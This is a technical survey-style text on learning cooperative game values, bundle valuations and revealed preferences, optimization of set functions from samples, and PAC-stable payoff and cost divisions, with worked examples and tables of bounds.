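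The proof uses networks made of several stages in a row. The narrowest stage limits the flow through such a network, so a coalition has a nonzero value only if it owns an edge in every stage. This condition can be written as a logical formula that is a conjunction of clauses, one for each stage. Finding a formula with a small fixed number of clauses (three or more) that fits a sample was already known to be hard, and a method for fitting flow networks would also solve that problem.

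This result concerns proper learning, in which the learner must output a hypothesis from the class being learned. A learner that only needs to make predictions may output a hypothesis outside that class. Learning theorists have long known that formulas with a fixed number of clauses belong to a larger class that is easy to fit, so the proof does not show that the values are hard to predict.

Flow games also become easy to learn if every sampled coalition is a single path from s to t. The value of a path is the smallest capacity on it. The learner sets each edge's capacity to the highest value of any sampled path that uses the edge. A path's value never exceeds the capacity of any of its edges, so no estimate exceeds the true capacity. Every edge on a sampled path also gets an estimate of at least that path's value, so the smallest estimate on the path equals the path's value.

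Suppose edges a and b, with capacities 5 and 3, lead from s to a middle node, and edges c and d, with capacities 8 and 4, lead from there to t. If the sample contains the paths a–c (worth 5) and b–d (worth 3), the estimates are 5 for a and c and 3 for b and d. The predicted value is then 3 for both b–c, which is correct, and a–d, whose true value is 4. Since each estimate is either 0 or one of at most n true capacities, there are at most (n + 1)^n hypotheses. For 20 edges, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the finite-class bound gives 639 samples. The guarantee covers only new paths, not coalitions with several routes.

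In a vector voting game, a coalition wins if it reaches the quota in each of k weighted votes, as when a decision needs a majority of both member states and population. Finding a game that fits the sample is a linear program when k = 1 but NP-hard when k = 2, even though the VC dimension for two votes and 20 players is at most 217 by a bound from Blumer and colleagues.

A marginal contribution net is a list of rules such as "add 7 if players 1 and 2 are present and player 3 is absent", and a coalition's value is the sum of the rules that apply to it. With unlimited rules, these nets can describe any game, so learning them takes exponentially many samples. If the list has to fit in b bits, there are at most 2^b nets, so a number of samples proportional to b is enough. Fitting a net to the samples is at least as hard as learning formulas in disjunctive normal form (an "or" of several "and"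 conditions). Balcan and colleagues call that problem intractable, but the work they cite gives an algorithm that runs in roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) time, which suggests the problem is hard but doesn't prove it.

In a conjunctive skill game, each player has certain skills, and a coalition wins if its members together have every skill that a list of tasks requires. If the learner knows who has which skills, learning the game is the key-people problem with skills in place of people. If the learner doesn't know the players' skills, each required skill becomes a clause ("someone in the coalition can do this"), and the problem resembles the one that makes network flow hard to learn.

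| Class of games | Is a polynomial sample enough? | Is a fitting game easy to find? |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone simple games | no | yes |
| One minimum winning coalition | yes | yes |
| Induced subgraph games | yes | yes |
| Threshold task games, k tasks | yes | yes |
| Network flow, any coalitions | yes, for capacities of bounded length | no, unless NP = RP |
| Network flow, paths only | yes | yes |
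| Vector voting, two or more votes | yes | no, unless P = NP |
| Marginal contribution nets of bounded length | yes | no fast method known |
| Conjunctive skill games, players' skills known | yes | yes |

Some hedonic games are also learnable, such as those in which a player's value for a group is the sum of their values for its members.

### Valuations for bundles of goods

A buyer's valuation assigns a number to every bundle of goods, just as a characteristic function assigns one to every coalition of players. Economists usually assume that valuations have certain general properties, rather than that a few weights describe them. Most of these properties rule out complementary goods, such as left and right shoes. Three nested classes of valuations are standard, and in all three the value never falls when goods are added to a bundle.

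- A valuation f is submodular if a good adds no more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one inside it: f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T) ≤ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) whenever S is contained in T and i is not in T.
- It is XOS if it is the maximum of several additive valuations. A traveller who will visit only one destination, and who adds up the attractions there, has an XOS valuation.
- It is subadditive if two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values: f(S ∪ T) ≤ f(S) + f(T).

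Every submodular valuation is XOS, and every XOS valuation is subadditive, but neither converse holds. Suppose a person can take only one trip, either to the lake, where swimming and boating are worth 2 each, or to the mountains, where skiing is worth 3. Adding boating to skiing alone adds no value, but adding it to skiing and swimming raises the value from 3 to 4, so this XOS valuation is not submodular. A valuation on three goods that assigns 1 to any one or two of them and 2 to all three is subadditive but not XOS, because any additive function that gives the three goods a total of 2 gives some pair at least 4/3, which is more than the pair is worth.

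Predicting exact values in these classes is too much to ask. Balcan and Harvey (2010), in *Submodular Functions*, introduced a weaker goal called PMAC learning, for "probably mostly approximately correct". With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the learned function f must satisfy

f(S) ≤ f*(S) ≤ α f(S)

for at least a 1 − ε share of new bundles S, where f* is the true valuation. The case α = 1 is ordinary PAC learning. The factor α limits how large the errors are on most bundles, while ε limits how often the prediction may miss that range altogether.

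They gave a fast algorithm that achieves a factor of about √n for submodular valuations of n goods, with a number of samples roughly proportional to n/ε. It relies on an earlier theorem that any such f* has non-negative weights w satisfying w(S) ≤ f*(S)² ≤ n·w(S), where w(S) is the sum of the weights in S. The learner doesn't know w, but it can look for weights that satisfy nearly the same inequalities. It turns each sampled bundle S into one of two labeled points, chosen by a coin flip. The positive point pairs S with f*(S)², and the negative point pairs S with a number slightly above n·f*(S)². The theorem guarantees that some linear rule separates the positive points from the negative ones, so learning such a rule is an ordinary PAC problem. Any rule that classifies both points of a bundle correctly confines f*(S)² to a range whose ends differ by a factor of about n, which determines f*(S)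 to within a factor of about √n.

For 100 goods, √n is 10, so a bundle with an estimated value of 10 may be worth anything from 10 to 100. This estimate is of little use for testing whether a division is in the core. If we consider players instead of goods, we can't tell from it whether a payment of 30 would keep the coalition from leaving.

### The hard instances

Balcan and Harvey also proved that no learner with a polynomial number of samples can achieve a factor better than n^(1/3), up to logarithmic terms. This limit holds even if the learner knows D and can choose which bundles to ask about. The algorithm's factor is about n^(1/6) times this limit.

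The hard valuations come from matroids. A matroid labels some sets of items as independent, by analogy with linearly independent vectors, and the rank of a set is the size of its largest independent subset. Rank functions are always submodular. Balcan and Harvey start from a family of sets of equal size A₁, …, A_k, where k grows faster than any polynomial in n, and want to choose whether each set has a high or low rank. To lower the rank of a set, they cap how many of its items an independent set may contain.

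These caps alone would define a matroid if the sets were disjoint, but so many sets must overlap, and caps on overlapping sets generally don't define one. The construction therefore also caps the rank of the union of any few low-rank sets, at the sum of their separate caps minus the number of items double-counted because of overlap. It uses a family in which any few sets overlap very little, which keeps the extra caps from lowering the wrong ranks. Every pattern of high and low ranks is then possible, with the high ranks about n^(1/3) times the low ones. As with the half-size coalitions, the values of the sampled sets carry no information about the others, and a polynomial sample covers only a tiny part of the family.

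*Learning Valuation Functions* (Balcan, Constantin and colleagues, 2011) gives a simpler and stronger hard instance for XOS valuations. Each set in a family includes each good with probability 1/√n, so a set has about √n goods and any two sets share one good on average. With high probability, no two sets share more than about log n goods, even if the number of sets is superpolynomial in n. Some of the sets are favourites, and a bundle is worth the largest number of goods it shares with any favourite. A favourite is therefore worth about √n, while any other set in the family is worth at most about log n. A learner cannot tell whether a set it has not seen is a favourite, so it cannot achieve an approximation factor much below √n/log n.

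They prove a matching upper bound of √n for XOS valuations, using the same separation method. Every subadditive valuation is within a factor of about log n of some XOS valuation, so the method also gives a factor of √n log n for subadditive valuations. The bounds below omit logarithmic terms.

| Class of valuations | Factor that a fast algorithm achieves | Factor that no polynomial sample can beat |
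|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes | √n | n^(1/3) |
| Submodular | √n | n^(1/3) |
| XOS | √n | √n |
| Subadditive | √n | √n |

A buyer has a gross substitutes valuation if raising the prices of some goods never makes the buyer drop a good whose price stayed the same. The first row is surprising because economists regard this class as easy, since market-clearing prices exist when every buyer's valuation belongs to it. But every matroid rank function has the gross substitutes property, so the hard instance applies in full to this class.

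### When better estimates are possible

Simple valuations are easier to learn than these bounds suggest. Suppose f* is the maximum of R additive functions. For any whole number L, the average of their L-th powers on a bundle S lies between f*(S)^L/R and f*(S)^L, so its L-th root approximates f*(S) within a factor of R^(1/L). The average is a polynomial of degree L, and it becomes linear if one treats every group of up to L goods as a separate feature. With R = 16 and 50 goods, L = 2 gives a factor of about 4 from 1,275 features, and L = 4 gives about 2 from roughly 250,000. Increasing L improves the approximation but requires a larger sample and computing time that grows like n^L, where n is the number of goods.

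A traveller's values are also easy to learn when each possible destination has at most R attractions, however many destinations there are. The learner gives each attraction the lowest value of any sampled bundle that contains it, then estimates a bundle's value as the highest value given to any of its attractions. For sampled bundles, this estimate is never too high and is too low by at most a factor of R. Balcan, Constantin and colleagues prove that nearly the same factor holds for most new bundles.

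Submodular valuations are easier to learn when goods keep much of their stand-alone value as the buyer gets other goods. Curvature measures the largest share of that value that any good can lose when the buyer already has everything else. According to *Curvature and Optimal Algorithms for Learning and Minimizing Submodular Functions* (2013), if curvature is at most 1/2, the values of bundles of any size can be learned within a factor below 3. Under the same condition, if the stand-alone values are known, adding them up approximates a bundle's value within a factor of 2.

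The distribution matters as well. Balcan and Harvey show that the value of a random bundle stays close to its average if each good enters the bundle independently and no single good changes the value by more than 1. A simple algorithm can then approximate the valuation within a constant factor. *Representation, Approximation and Learning of Submodular Functions Using Low-rank Decision Trees* (2013) gives this factor's dependence on ε as log(1/ε) for valuations whose smallest non-zero value is at least 1. The same paper points out that measuring the average size of the error instead of a factor doesn't avoid the hardness for general distributions, where no polynomial-time learner can guarantee a better than trivial average error.

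### Learning from offers that buyers accept or refuse

Sellers usually see only whether a customer buys a bundle, not how much the customer values it. Balcan, Constantin and colleagues therefore consider a learner that quotes one price for each sampled bundle and observes only whether the customer accepts. If some power of the valuation is within a fixed factor of an additive function, as in the √n results, the learner achieves almost the same factor with a sample larger by roughly log H, where H is the highest possible value.

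The learner picks each price at random from a list in which every price is a fixed percentage above the previous one. With steps of 10% and values up to 1,000, the list has 74 prices. For any bundle, the price just below its value and the price just above it each have a 1 in 74 chance of being quoted. A badly wrong estimate would misclassify at least one of these two offers, so the learner meets its target error rate for bundles if its error rate on offers is 74 times lower than that target.

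### Predicting purchases at new prices

In many purchase records, each good has its own price and the buyer chooses the bundle. Economists have studied such data since Paul Samuelson introduced the theory of revealed preference in 1938. They usually asked whether any utility function could explain the observed purchases. In the learning version, prices p and a budget B are drawn from a distribution, the buyer chooses the best bundle x with p·x ≤ B, and the learner must predict the buyer's choice for new prices and budgets from the same distribution.

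Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, credit Beigman and Vohra (2006) with first posing the problem this way. Explaining past purchases is far easier than predicting new ones. Sydney Afriat proved in the 1960s that if any increasing utility function explains a finite set of purchases, then so does a concave, piecewise linear one. Beigman and Vohra proved that this class is too rich for prediction. Without further restrictions on the utility function, no finite sample gives a useful guarantee for every distribution.

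Exact prediction fails even with only two divisible goods. Suppose we choose 1,000 points on a smooth indifference curve (a curve of bundles the buyer likes equally) that bends toward the origin. At each point, one budget line just touches the curve. Every other chosen point lies above this line, so the buyer could not have afforded it. The same is true if we replace each point with either of two bundles very close to it on its own budget line. No purchase then reveals a preference over any other purchased bundle, so the choices cannot contradict each other, and all 2^1000 combinations are consistent with some utility function. The same construction works for any number of points. Beigman and Vohra also found that learning from a finite sample is possible if the utility function meets a condition that limits jumps in demand.

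Zadimoghaddam and Roth gave the first fast algorithms, for specific kinds of buyer. The simplest kind has a linear utility function, with a fixed value vᵢ per unit of good i, and can buy at most one unit of each good. Such a buyer ranks the goods by value per dollar, vᵢ/pᵢ, and buys in that order until the money runs out. For example, a buyer with a budget of 2.5 might face prices of 2, 1 and 1 for goods 1, 2 and 3. If the buyer takes all of good 2, three-quarters of good 1 and none of good 3, then good 2 is worth at least half as much as good 1, and good 1 is worth at least twice as much as good 3. The algorithm collects these bounds on the ratio of values for every pair of goods and predicts purchases using any values that satisfy them. With n goods, it needs about n²/ε observations, ignoring logarithmic terms.

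In *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014) reduced the number of samples needed to about n/ε and proved that no algorithm can do much better. For 20 goods and ε = 0.1, this lowers the main term from 4,000 to 200, before constants. They treat each possible bundle as a label, and the buyer's choice as the label with the highest linear score. A support vector machine, a standard method that maximizes the margin between right and wrong labels, then finds suitable values. There are too many bundles to check one by one, but comparing each purchase with the second-best bundle is enough, and finding that bundle takes time proportional to n.

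The same approach covers several other kinds of utility function, and also buyers whose choices fit a linear one only most of the time. Surprisingly, a purchase can be more informative than the stated value of a bundle, because the buyer has already compared every affordable bundle. For example, a Leontief buyer wants goods in fixed proportions, like a cook following a recipe. A single purchase reveals those proportions, which is enough to predict all future purchases, while the best bound Balcan, Daniely and colleagues give for learning from stated values is about n/ε samples.

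Zhang and Conitzer study indivisible goods and a buyer with no budget limit, who wants at most k goods and takes those with the largest positive difference between value and price. They show that the Natarajan dimension of this problem is n. The upper bound comes from a graph with n + 1 nodes, one for each good and one for "buy nothing". Each price list in a shattered set gives an edge comparing two nodes, so n + 1 price lists would create a cycle. Some pattern of choices would then require the buyer to prefer each option on the cycle to the next by margins that no set of values can satisfy. Learning takes at least on the order of n/ε observations, and at most about k ln n + ln(1/ε) times that many. Finding values that fit the data is fast, since every constraint limits either one value or the difference between two.

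A seller who chooses the prices can learn the values exactly. With 50 goods, whole-number values up to 1,000 and a buyer who takes at most five, there are 1,001^50 possible valuations but only about 2.4 million possible purchases per round, so at least 24 rounds are necessary. Zhang and Conitzer give a version of binary search that uses close to the minimum number of rounds when the buyer's limit is small compared with the number of goods. *Learning What's going on* (2014) considers a harder kind of record, in which several buyers take goods in an order of priority that the observer must also work out.

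Zhang and Conitzer also tested their passive learner on simulated buyers with random values and prices. The error rate fell below 10% within 500 observations, with up to 100 goods when buyers wanted one and 50 goods when they wanted up to 25. The error rate depended much less on n and k than the upper bound suggests. But the simulated prices were independent across goods, while the lower bound comes from price lists designed to be uninformative.

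## Maximizing a set function from samples

A manager who can predict the value of most teams may still be unable to pick the best one. For example, 40 employees can form about 138 billion teams of 20. Suppose that exactly one of these teams is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, and that the manager sees only the values of a random sample of teams, with every team equally likely to be drawn.

| Goal | What counts as success | What works here |
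|---|---|---|
| Predict values | the prediction is right for most new teams | predict 0 for every team |
| Find a PAC maximum | few new teams are worth more than the chosen one | choose any team |
| Find the true maximum | the chosen team is worth nearly as much as the best one | nothing short of seeing the valuable team |

The first two goals require no data. For the third, a million records have about a 1 in 138,000 chance of including the valuable team. If they don't include it, we learn only that it is one of the remaining 138 billion. Jha and Zick analyse a method that returns the best sampled case, which achieves the second goal but not the third.

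This example is hard even without the restriction to samples, since a manager who could ask for the value of any team would still need about 69 billion questions on average to find the best one. To show that sampling causes the difficulty, one needs functions that are easy to maximize by asking questions and easy to predict from samples, but hard to maximize from samples.

### Optimization from samples

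Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015), in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, found such functions. In their framework, a function f assigns a value to every subset of n elements. The learner sees polynomially many sets drawn from D, with their values, and must choose a set S of at most k elements. A class of functions is α-optimizable from samples over D if some algorithm guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, that

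E[f(S)] ≥ α · max f(T), over all sets T of at most k elements.

The expectation covers any random choices the algorithm makes. The factor α is at most 1 here, so α = 0.5 means half of the maximum. Without the size limit, monotone functions would be trivial to maximize, because the set of all elements has the highest value. The algorithm may take unlimited time, so an impossibility result in this framework reflects a limit on the information in the samples. The definition considers one distribution at a time because no algorithm could succeed on all of them. For example, if D always returns the empty set, the samples contain no information.

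The functions in question are coverage functions. Each element covers some items, each item has a weight, and a set's value is the total weight of the items that at least one of its elements covers. If the elements are salespeople and the items are clients, a team's value is the total business of the clients that at least one member knows. Coverage functions are monotone and submodular. If one can ask for the value of any set, a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the element that increases the value most gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum. Coverage functions are also much easier to learn than general submodular functions, since PMAC learning can predict most of their values to within any fixed percentage, for any D.

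Nevertheless, Balkanski and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the maximum from polynomially many samples, whatever D is. They rule out any factor better than about n^(−1/5). If the number of items is polynomial in n, the bound is 2^(−Ω(√log n)), which shrinks more slowly than any negative power of n but still goes to zero. The result holds even if the learner knows which items each element covers and lacks only the weights.

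### How the construction hides the good elements

The proof uses r groups of k elements each, with one good group and the rest bad. A few elements from a good group must be worth the same as equally many from a bad group, but the values must differ greatly when there are many elements. In a simplified version, the values match for up to two elements per group. Each element in the good group covers one item of its own and one item that the whole group shares, and every item is worth 1. In a bad group, the items are worth 4 in total, and each element added covers half of what is still uncovered.

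| Elements chosen from one group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the good group | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Value in a bad group | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.875 | 3.996 |

Suppose there are 100 groups of 10,000 elements each, and the learner may choose 10,000 elements. The whole good group is worth 10,001. If no sample includes more than two elements from the same group, the learner cannot tell which group is good, even if it knows all the groups. Choosing one group at random gives about 104 on average. Choosing 100 elements from every group gives about 497, or 5% of the maximum, and no choice made without knowing the good group does better on average.

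Larger sampled sets would reveal the good group in this version, because three of its elements are worth 4 instead of 3.5. The full construction makes the good and bad values agree for up to about log log n elements per group, which hides the good group in almost all sets of up to roughly n^(3/5) elements. To hide it in larger sets, the construction adds masking elements, which make up nearly all of the n elements. Each covers a small random portion of the items that the groups cover. A larger set almost certainly includes enough masking elements to cover all of these items, so its value is the same whichever group is good.

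The learner can't get a high value from masking elements, because it may choose only about n^(2/5) elements, and that many masking elements cover only about n^(−1/5) of the total weight. With 10 billion elements, for example, covering everything takes about a million masking elements, but the learner may choose only about 10,000, which cover about 1%.

The problem arises for every distribution D. The proof chooses the groups at random after fixing D, so the value of any given set almost certainly doesn't depend on which group is good. This almost certainly holds for all the sets in a polynomial sample at once. Sets that would reveal the good group are very rare under D, which is also why a learner can predict most values well.

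For monotone submodular functions in general, the best possible factor is n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic terms, or about a tenth for n = 10,000 elements. Balkanski and colleagues achieve it with a distribution that mixes sets of k, √n and √n + 1 elements. Their algorithm estimates how much each element adds to a random set and groups elements with similar estimates into bins. It then returns, with equal probability, either the best sampled set of size k or k random elements from a random bin.

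### Minimizing submodular and convex functions

An algorithm that can ask for the value of any set can minimize any submodular function in polynomial time. Balkanski and Singer, in *Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples* (2017), show that samples are again not enough. One of their examples resembles the single valuable team. It has n elements, of which √n are good. A set S has value 1/2 + |S|/(2n), unless it includes every good element, in which case its value is the number of its bad elements divided by 2n. The minimum is 0, reached only by the set of all good elements and no bad ones.

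With 10,000 elements, a uniformly random set includes all 100 good ones with probability 2^(−100). A learner that never sees such a set can't find a set with a value much below 1/2. But 10,001 well-chosen queries would be enough to identify the good elements, because removing a bad element from the full set lowers the value slightly, while removing a good one raises it by more than 1/2.

Some distributions include these nearly full sets, so the general proof again uses masking elements. For submodular functions with values between 0 and 1, Balkanski and Singer prove that, for any distribution D, no algorithm can use polynomially many samples to guarantee a set whose value exceeds the minimum by much less than 1/2. The functions in this proof are PAC-learnable, in the sense that a learner can make its average absolute error small. Choosing between the empty set and the full set by a coin flip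 gives a value within 1/2 of the minimum on average, without any data.

Convex functions are the standard example of functions that are easy to minimize, because moving downhill always leads towards the minimum. In *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function* (2017), Balkanski and Singer show that finding a non-trivial approximation of the minimum generally takes a number of samples exponential in the dimension n, even if the function is PAC-learnable. They also prove strong lower bounds for strongly convex or Lipschitz continuous functions, but find some classes and distributions for which a polynomial number of samples is enough.

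*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restates the result for convex functions from the cube [0, 1]^n to [0, 1]. Learning the hard functions takes a number of samples proportional to (n + log(1/δ))/(ε⁴δ), which is only linear in n, but no algorithm can guarantee a value much less than 1/2 above the minimum. Choosing the centre of the cube guarantees a value at most 1/2 above the minimum without any data. The centre is the midpoint between the minimizer and the point opposite it, so by convexity its value is at most the average of theirs.

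### Bounded curvature

Curvature c, the largest share of its stand-alone value that an element can lose, is 0 for additive functions and close to 1 in the hard coverage instances. Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, in *The Power of Optimization from Samples* (2016), give an algorithm for monotone submodular functions that guarantees a factor of

(1 − c)/(1 + c − c²),

minus a term that vanishes as n grows. They assume that D is uniform over all sets of at most k elements and that the learner knows c, which they show it can't learn from the samples. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve a better factor under these assumptions. The table compares it with 1 − c/e, the best factor for a polynomial number of questions.

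| Curvature | Guarantee from samples | Guarantee with questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 63% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 82% |
| 0.75 | 21% | 72% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 63% |

The algorithm estimates how much each element adds, on average, to a random set R of k − 1 elements by subtracting the average value of sampled sets of size k − 1 without the element from the average value of sampled sets of size k with it. Let S be the k elements with the highest estimates. The algorithm returns S if (1 − c) times the sum of their estimates is at least the average value of R, and otherwise returns a random set.

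Let x be the average value of R as a share of the maximum. By the definition of curvature, R adds at least (1 − c)x to the best set. The elements of the best set therefore add at least 1 − cx to R in total, and the estimates for the elements of S total at least as much. Curvature also implies that S is worth at least 1 − c times the sum of its estimates, so S achieves at least (1 − c)(1 − cx). This guarantee falls as x rises, while a random set achieves x on average. The worst case is when the two are equal, and solving x = (1 − c)(1 − cx) gives the factor above.

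A simpler algorithm that always returns S guarantees (1 − c)², which is 25% instead of 40% when c = 0.5. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) proves the same (1 − c)² factor for methods that choose training data by scoring each example's contribution.

### Samples that name the covered items

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions*, let each sample list the items that a set covers, instead of giving only their number. All items have weight 1 in their model. This matters because, with unknown weights, the impossibility theorem applies even if the learner knows what every element covers. They make three assumptions about D:

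- every sampled set has at most k elements;
- each element appears with a probability of at least 1/n^b, for some constant b;
- the appearances of different elements are negatively correlated, so, roughly speaking, the presence of one never makes the others more likely.

The uniform distribution over sets of size k meets all three.

The algorithm estimates what an element covers by taking the items that are covered in every sample containing that element. This estimate includes everything the element covers, but it may also include extra items that other elements happened to cover each time. Because of the negative correlation, other elements cover such an item at least as often in samples generally, so almost any sample covers it. The algorithm runs a standard coverage method on the estimates, then returns either the resulting set or the first sampled set with equal probability. With high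 probability, these two sets together cover everything that the estimates attribute to the resulting set, so the returned set achieves at least half of that coverage on average.

The guarantee is about 32% of the maximum in polynomial time, or 50% with unlimited time. No algorithm can guarantee more than about half on every distribution that meets the assumptions. For the uniform distribution over sets of size k, a second algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the usual 63%, with mild limits on k and the number of items. If any one of the three assumptions is dropped, no constant factor is possible for some distributions.

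### Choosing among sampled sets

Weakening the goal can also restore a guarantee. In *Learning to Optimize Combinatorial Functions* (2018), Rosenfeld, Balkanski and colleagues consider a learner that trains on ordinary samples, then receives m new sets from D without their values. It must pick one whose value is within a given factor of the best of the m, with probability at least 1 − ε over the new sets. This is again trivial in the example of the single valuable team, because that team is almost never among the m sets. But it is more demanding than finding a PAC maximum, because the learner must choose among sets whose values it hasn't seen, and the size of the values matters as well as their rank.

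Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a learner can pick an approximately best set from m candidates exactly when the class of functions is PMAC-learnable, with essentially the same approximation factor. A learner with good predictions can pick the set with the highest predicted value. Its predictions must be right for all m candidates at once, so for 100 candidates and a 95% chance of success, the error rate per set must be about 1 in 2,000. Conversely, a learner that can pick well can predict a new set's value by comparing it with sampled sets of known value and basing its estimate on the most valuable one it ranks below the new set.

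They tested the approach on 4,155 Twitter hashtags, representing each by the first 5 to 15 active users who shared it. The task was to pick the hashtag that would eventually reach the most users. Their algorithm, which fits a coverage function to the network of users, clearly outperformed linear regression, extrapolation of early growth, a PMAC learner and a method based on the marginal estimates described above.

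### How accurate a learned function must be

Balkanski and colleagues prove that if a learner can estimate a monotone submodular function to within a factor of 1 ± 1/n² on every set, running the greedy algorithm on the estimate gives about 63% of the maximum. They also show that such accuracy isn't always necessary. For example, under a unit-demand function, a set's value is the value of its best element. If D is uniform over sets of size k, the best sampled set very probably includes the best element, so it has the maximum value. The learner may never find out the values of the worst elements, because sets that contain them almost always contain better ones too.

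Qian and colleagues require accuracy only on the sets that the optimization algorithm evaluates when it runs on the learned function. For the greedy algorithm, this is at most nk sets. If the estimates for these sets are within a factor of 1 ± β, and we write q for (1 − β)/(1 + β), the greedy algorithm's guarantee for a monotone submodular function is

(q/k) / (1 − q(1 − 1/k)) · (1 − q^k (1 − 1/k)^k).

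Small errors accumulate as the algorithm adds elements. If the values are accurate only to within 1%, the guarantee falls from 65% to 59% when k = 10, and from 63% to 31% when k = 100. Qian and colleagues prove similar results for local search on submodular functions and for gradient descent on convex functions, where the gradients must be accurate instead of the values. They also designed a method that learns from likely search paths. It had the best average rank among 25 methods on five tasks from Design-Bench, a benchmark for optimization from fixed data.

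When β is at most about 1/k, the formula guarantees a constant share of the maximum, so by the impossibility theorem, no learner can meet their condition for every coverage function from polynomially many samples.

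## Dividing a payoff so that most sampled coalitions are satisfied

A manager who can't identify the best team from a sample of records can still divide bonuses so that few teams will object. Balcan and colleagues call a payoff division x ε-probably stable under a distribution D if

Pr[x(S) ≥ v(S)] ≥ 1 − ε for a coalition S drawn from D.

A division that meets this condition is PAC-stable. In the terms of Jha and Zick, it is a PAC solution for the core.

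### The sampled linear program

To find such a division, Balcan and her co-authors use only the coalitions in the sample. They choose the payments that

minimize x₁ + … + xₙ, subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for every sampled coalition S.

This is a linear program with n unknowns and one constraint per record, so a computer can solve it quickly. Including a constraint for every possible coalition would give the payments with the smallest total that leave no coalition with a reason to object.

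The program must also require that no payment be negative, a condition the paper leaves out. Without it, the payment to a player who appears in no sampled coalition could fall without limit, and the total would have no minimum. If every player can earn at least 0 alone, payments that satisfy every coalition are never negative, so the condition excludes none of them.

In a three-player majority game, any two players or all three together can earn 1, and a single player earns nothing. The table shows what the program may return, depending on which pairs are sampled along with the full group.

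| Sampled pairs | Lowest total pay | Payments | Pairs that would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | {2, 3} |
| {1, 2} and {2, 3} | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | {1, 3} |
| all three | 1.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | none |

In the first row, players 2 and 3 receive nothing but could earn 1 together. If D produces {2, 3} with probability 0.02, a sample of 100 coalitions misses it with probability 0.98^100, or about 0.13. The payments 1, 0, 0 are still PAC-stable for ε = 0.02, because {2, 3} is the only coalition they leave unsatisfied.

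### Why it works for every game

The method works for any TU game, even one whose values can't be learned from a reasonable sample, because the core's solution dimension is at most n for every v. This bound holds because a payoff division acts as a linear classifier of coalitions. Each coalition S corresponds to a vector of n zeros and ones that record its members, plus one more coordinate equal to v(S). Then x(S) − v(S) is a weighted sum of these coordinates, with weights x₁, …, xₙ and −1. The coalition is satisfied if the sum is at least 0 and objects otherwise.

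These classifiers cannot shatter n + 1 coalitions. The membership lists of n + 1 coalitions have only n entries each, so they are linearly dependent. Some numbers c₁, …, cₙ₊₁, at least one of them positive, therefore make the sum of cⱼx(Sⱼ) equal 0 for every x. The sum of cⱼ(x(Sⱼ) − v(Sⱼ)) is then a number K that doesn't depend on x. If one division satisfied all the coalitions with positive cⱼ and none with negative cⱼ, K would be at least 0. If another did the reverse, K would be negative. At least one of these patterns is therefore impossible.

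The program's output satisfies every sampled coalition, so Jha and Zick's bound for consistent solutions applies. For 20 players, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Blumer and colleagues' explicit formula gives 11,236 samples, compared with more than a million possible coalitions.

A direct argument gives a smaller number. If a fixed rule settles ties, at most n constraints determine the solution of a linear program with n unknowns, and dropping any other constraint leaves the solution unchanged. Suppose we draw m + 1 coalitions and the last one objects to the division computed from the first m. Adding its constraint would change the solution, so it is one of the n or fewer coalitions that determine the solution for all m + 1. All m + 1 draws are equally likely to be among these, so the probability of an objection is at most n/(m + 1).

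With 20 players and 199 samples, at most 10% of new coalitions object on average. With 3,999 samples, the average is at most 0.5%, so the share exceeds 10% for at most one in 20 sets of samples, which meets the PAC guarantee. By contrast, learning the coalitions' values takes more than 92,378 samples for some monotone simple games of this size.

The number of samples has to grow with n, although the paper's theorem describes it as polynomial in 1/ε and log(1/δ) without mentioning n. Suppose each player can earn 1 alone and D produces only single players, all equally likely. The program then pays nothing to players who aren't in the sample, so with n/2 samples, a player newly drawn from D will object with probability at least 1/2.

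### The cost of stability

The payments the program returns may not add up to v(N), the amount available. If they add up to less, the manager can hand out the rest in any way, since raising a payment never creates an objection. If they add up to more, the sampled coalitions are enough to prove that the core is empty, and satisfying them all would require outside money.

The cost of stability, which Yoram Bachrach and colleagues introduced in 2009, is the smallest subsidy that, added to v(N), makes the core non-empty. In the majority game, satisfying all three pairs takes a total of 1.5, so the cost of stability is 0.5. In the earlier game with 90 to divide and every pair worth 70, it is 15.

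Balcan and her co-authors state that the program's total payoff never exceeds the cost of stability. This can't be right, because the majority game's cost of stability is 0.5, and any sample that contains a pair requires a total of at least 1. Their argument instead proves that the total is at most v(N) plus the cost of stability. That sum is the minimum of the full program, which has all the constraints of the sampled one and more, so its minimum is at least as high. The limit for the majority game is therefore 1.5. When the core is non-empty, the cost of stability is zero and the limit is v(N), as they state.

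### Sharing costs

Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii (2017), in *Statistical Cost Sharing*, independently proved a similar result for dividing costs. One example is a phone's battery use. Two apps that request the phone's location at almost the same moment need only one reading, so they use less battery together than they would separately. A division of the total cost is in the core if no group of apps is assigned more than it would consume by itself. The phone's records cover only the combinations of apps that have run together.

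Their method also satisfies every sampled coalition, but it requires the shares to add up to the known total cost. It works whenever the core is non-empty, with a number of samples proportional to (n + log(1/δ))/ε². They derived this number from a bound that also covers allocations that fail for some sampled coalitions. Because their allocations satisfy every sampled coalition, Jha and Zick's bound for consistent solutions applies and reduces the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to log(1/ε)/ε.

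They also give a bound that grows only with log n, for a weaker goal in which each satisfied coalition may pay slightly more than its cost. The proof uses a limit on the size of core payments. The players with positive shares pay at most their own joint cost, and the negative shares can't outweigh the positive ones, so the absolute values of all the shares add up to at most twice the highest cost of any coalition. With this kind of limit, linear functions of many variables can be learned from far fewer samples.

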